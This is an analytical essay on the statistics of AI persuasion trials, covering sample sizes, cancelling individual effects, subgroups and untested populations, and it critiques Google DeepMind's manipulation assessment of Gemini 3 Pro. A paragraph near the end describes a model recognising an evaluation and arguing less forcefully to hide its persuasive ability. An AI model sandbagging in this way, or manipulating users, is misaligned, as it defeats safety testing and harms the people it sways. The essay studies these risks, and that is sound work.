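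On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one percentage point is 0.02 SD. Ruling out a shift that small would take about 43,000 people per group, or 86,000 in all, if participants didn't rate their views beforehand. The three *Levers* experiments had 76,977 people combined and many conditions to compare. A trial with a few hundred people can't show that a chatbot has less influence than an advertisement.

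The number of users matters too, since a one-point shift among 300 million users would be a net change of 3 million answers. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring mild harms in their trials, since low-level harm to individuals could add up to large-scale harm to society. But the importance of a shift also depends on the subject. It would be far more serious for three million people to stop taking a necessary medicine than to switch brands of toothpaste.

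But a larger bound makes a trial cheaper. Doubling the bound cuts the required sample by three-quarters, so a company that tests its own chatbot has a reason to choose a large one. Publishing the bound and the reasons for it before the trial would make it harder to do this unnoticed.

Even a well-chosen bound on the average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. An average shift of 0.3 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.3 points, or that one person in a hundred moved by 30 and the rest didn't move.

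### An unchanged average can hide changed people

Suppose 50% of people support rent caps in both the AI group and the control group. The chatbot may have changed nobody's answer. Or it may have changed the answer of everyone who talked to it, leading half of them to support caps they would otherwise have opposed and the other half to oppose caps they would otherwise have supported. Both possibilities produce 50% in each group, so comparing the averages can't show which one occurred.

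More generally, let p₁ be the share who support caps in the AI group and p₀ the share in the control group. Apart from sampling error, the share of people whose answer the chatbot changed lies between

|p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀

With 50% in both groups, these bounds are 0% and 100%. With 60% in one group and 50% in the other, they are still wide, at 10% and 90%. The bounds are narrower for rare actions. If 3% of the AI group and 2% of the control group donate, the chatbot changed the decisions of between 1% and 5% of people.

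A chatbot is unlikely to change everyone's answer, but it could plausibly move some people in opposite directions, so that some of the changes cancel out in the average. In the second audit by Princeton CITP, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards each user's own party when memory was on, but were not more partisan overall. If answers like these moved people's beliefs, Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions, and the two groups could grow further apart while the average stayed the same.

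*The AI's Poker Face* reports opposing effects of 0.59 and 0.75 points for its two persuaders. These would have averaged out to a shift of only 0.08 points if the researchers had ignored which side each persuader took. Researchers avoid this by scoring each change according to the side the chatbot took, but they can't when they don't know which way an AI pushes each person.

### What subgroups can reveal

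Participants' first answers can narrow the bounds on individual effects. In the rent-cap example, suppose that half of each group supported caps at the start. At the end, in both the AI group and the control group, 95% of initial supporters still support caps and 5% of initial opponents now do. Overall support is still 50% in each group. Applying the formula separately to initial supporters and initial opponents shows that the chatbot changed the answers of at most 10% of people, whereas the upper bound from the overall averages was 100%.

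Researchers can also compare how much people's changes vary within each group. With the earlier figures for the rent-cap trial, the SD of people's changes during one sitting is about 10.4 points. If the chatbot moved a random half of people up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average would stay the same but the SD would rise to about 14.4. An experiment with 1,000 people per group would easily detect that increase. Equal SDs make large cancelling effects less likely but don't exclude them, since the chatbot could also have reduced the changes of people who would otherwise have changed a lot.

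Comparing effects between subgroups, such as renters and owners, takes far more people than measuring the average effect. If the subgroups are equal in size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. A trial that finds no significant difference between renters and owners may have been too small to detect one.

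Looking at many subgroups also produces false positives. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on any of 14 characteristics. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that it depended on two. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4. The researchers had chosen the characteristics beforehand, which makes these results more credible than patterns found by searching the data. The first difference may exist partly because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

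Subgroup analysis works only for characteristics that researchers measured. If a chatbot persuades renters who worry about eviction and annoys renters who don't, separating renters from owners won't reveal the difference.

### People and situations outside the trial

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from chance. It doesn't include uncertainty about the topics, groups of people or kinds of conversation that researchers left out.

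A finding of no effect on one topic may not apply to another, because people may have firm views on one and hardly any on the other. In the trials by Akbulut and colleagues, results differed between policy, finance and health, and between countries, so a null result on rent caps in Britain is weak evidence about investments in India. The outcome measured matters too, since the petition experiments suggest that people's actions can change even when their attitudes don't.

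A null result can also depend on the direction of the argument. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a chatbot that tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The chatbot made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make them more confident. Some participants may have started too close to the top of the scale for an increase to show.

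Vulnerable people are often missing from trials, because researchers exclude them for their own protection or they don't join survey panels. Including them might not reveal an effect if they are rare. If a chatbot moved one person in a thousand by 40 points and nobody else, the average effect would be 0.04 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting that would take almost nine million people in each group. Researchers would learn more by recruiting people known to be at risk, such as very lonely people, with safeguards in place and without trying to harm them.

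A finding of no effect over eight weeks also doesn't rule out an effect from longer use. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but some people may use the same chatbot for years and come to rely on it for advice they once got from friends.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are, as Chen and colleagues found, so a null result for one model doesn't rule out an effect from competing or later models.

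Finally, a model might recognize a persuasion trial and argue less forcefully there than in ordinary use. The trial would then find a small effect however many people took part. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own setting, and 1 of 4 on stealth. Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to undermine human control. These findings make it less likely that the model deliberately hid its persuasive ability in its manipulation trial, but a later model may be more capable. Researchers can look for differences in behavior by comparing a model's messages in trials with its messages in similar ordinary conversations.

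Effects can also go undetected outside experiments, which is a problem for Tadepalli's argument from the lack of visible persuasion there. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would not reveal a one-point shift.

### Google's judgement on Gemini 3 Pro

Google has had to use results like these to decide whether to release a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional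 harm on a severe scale.

Two months later, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. The main evidence was a trial with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a model with instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards. The researchers measured changes in belief and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results also did not come near the "alert threshold", which Google DeepMind sets below the critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. The company judged the model acceptable to release.

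The comparison with the older model is weak evidence of safety, partly because matching an older model is reassuring only if that model was safe. Even if 421 people had talked with each model, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 50% would be about 7 percentage points, and the trial could reliably detect only a true difference of about 10 points or more. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it more effective, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest increase.

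The comparison with the alert threshold is more relevant, because it tests whether the effect is below a level that would matter. Under the framework, Google DeepMind also rightly adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. It initially did this for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because of the help the model might give with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis then convinced Google DeepMind that the model was below the critical level.

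For manipulation, though, outsiders can't check the judgement. Google DeepMind published the trial's results but not the value of the alert threshold, so nobody else can tell how far below it the upper end of the interval was. The definition doesn't give a number either, and instead uses words such as "substantially" and "severe".

The 610-person trial was also narrow, since the threshold covers high-stakes contexts in general and the trial did not measure financial choices. In the nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues published in 2026, the manipulative chatbot had its largest lead over the cards on those choices. Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found few overtly harmful answers, but they did not test whether the answers would change anyone's mind.

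Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects to revise it. In March 2026, the company described the nine studies' methods as the foundation for its manipulation tests (Google DeepMind, 2026). Version 3.1 of the framework, published that April, still includes the level (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). If the company published the alert threshold next to the interval for each outcome, other researchers could judge whether a trial had ruled out a dangerous effect or only failed to detect one.
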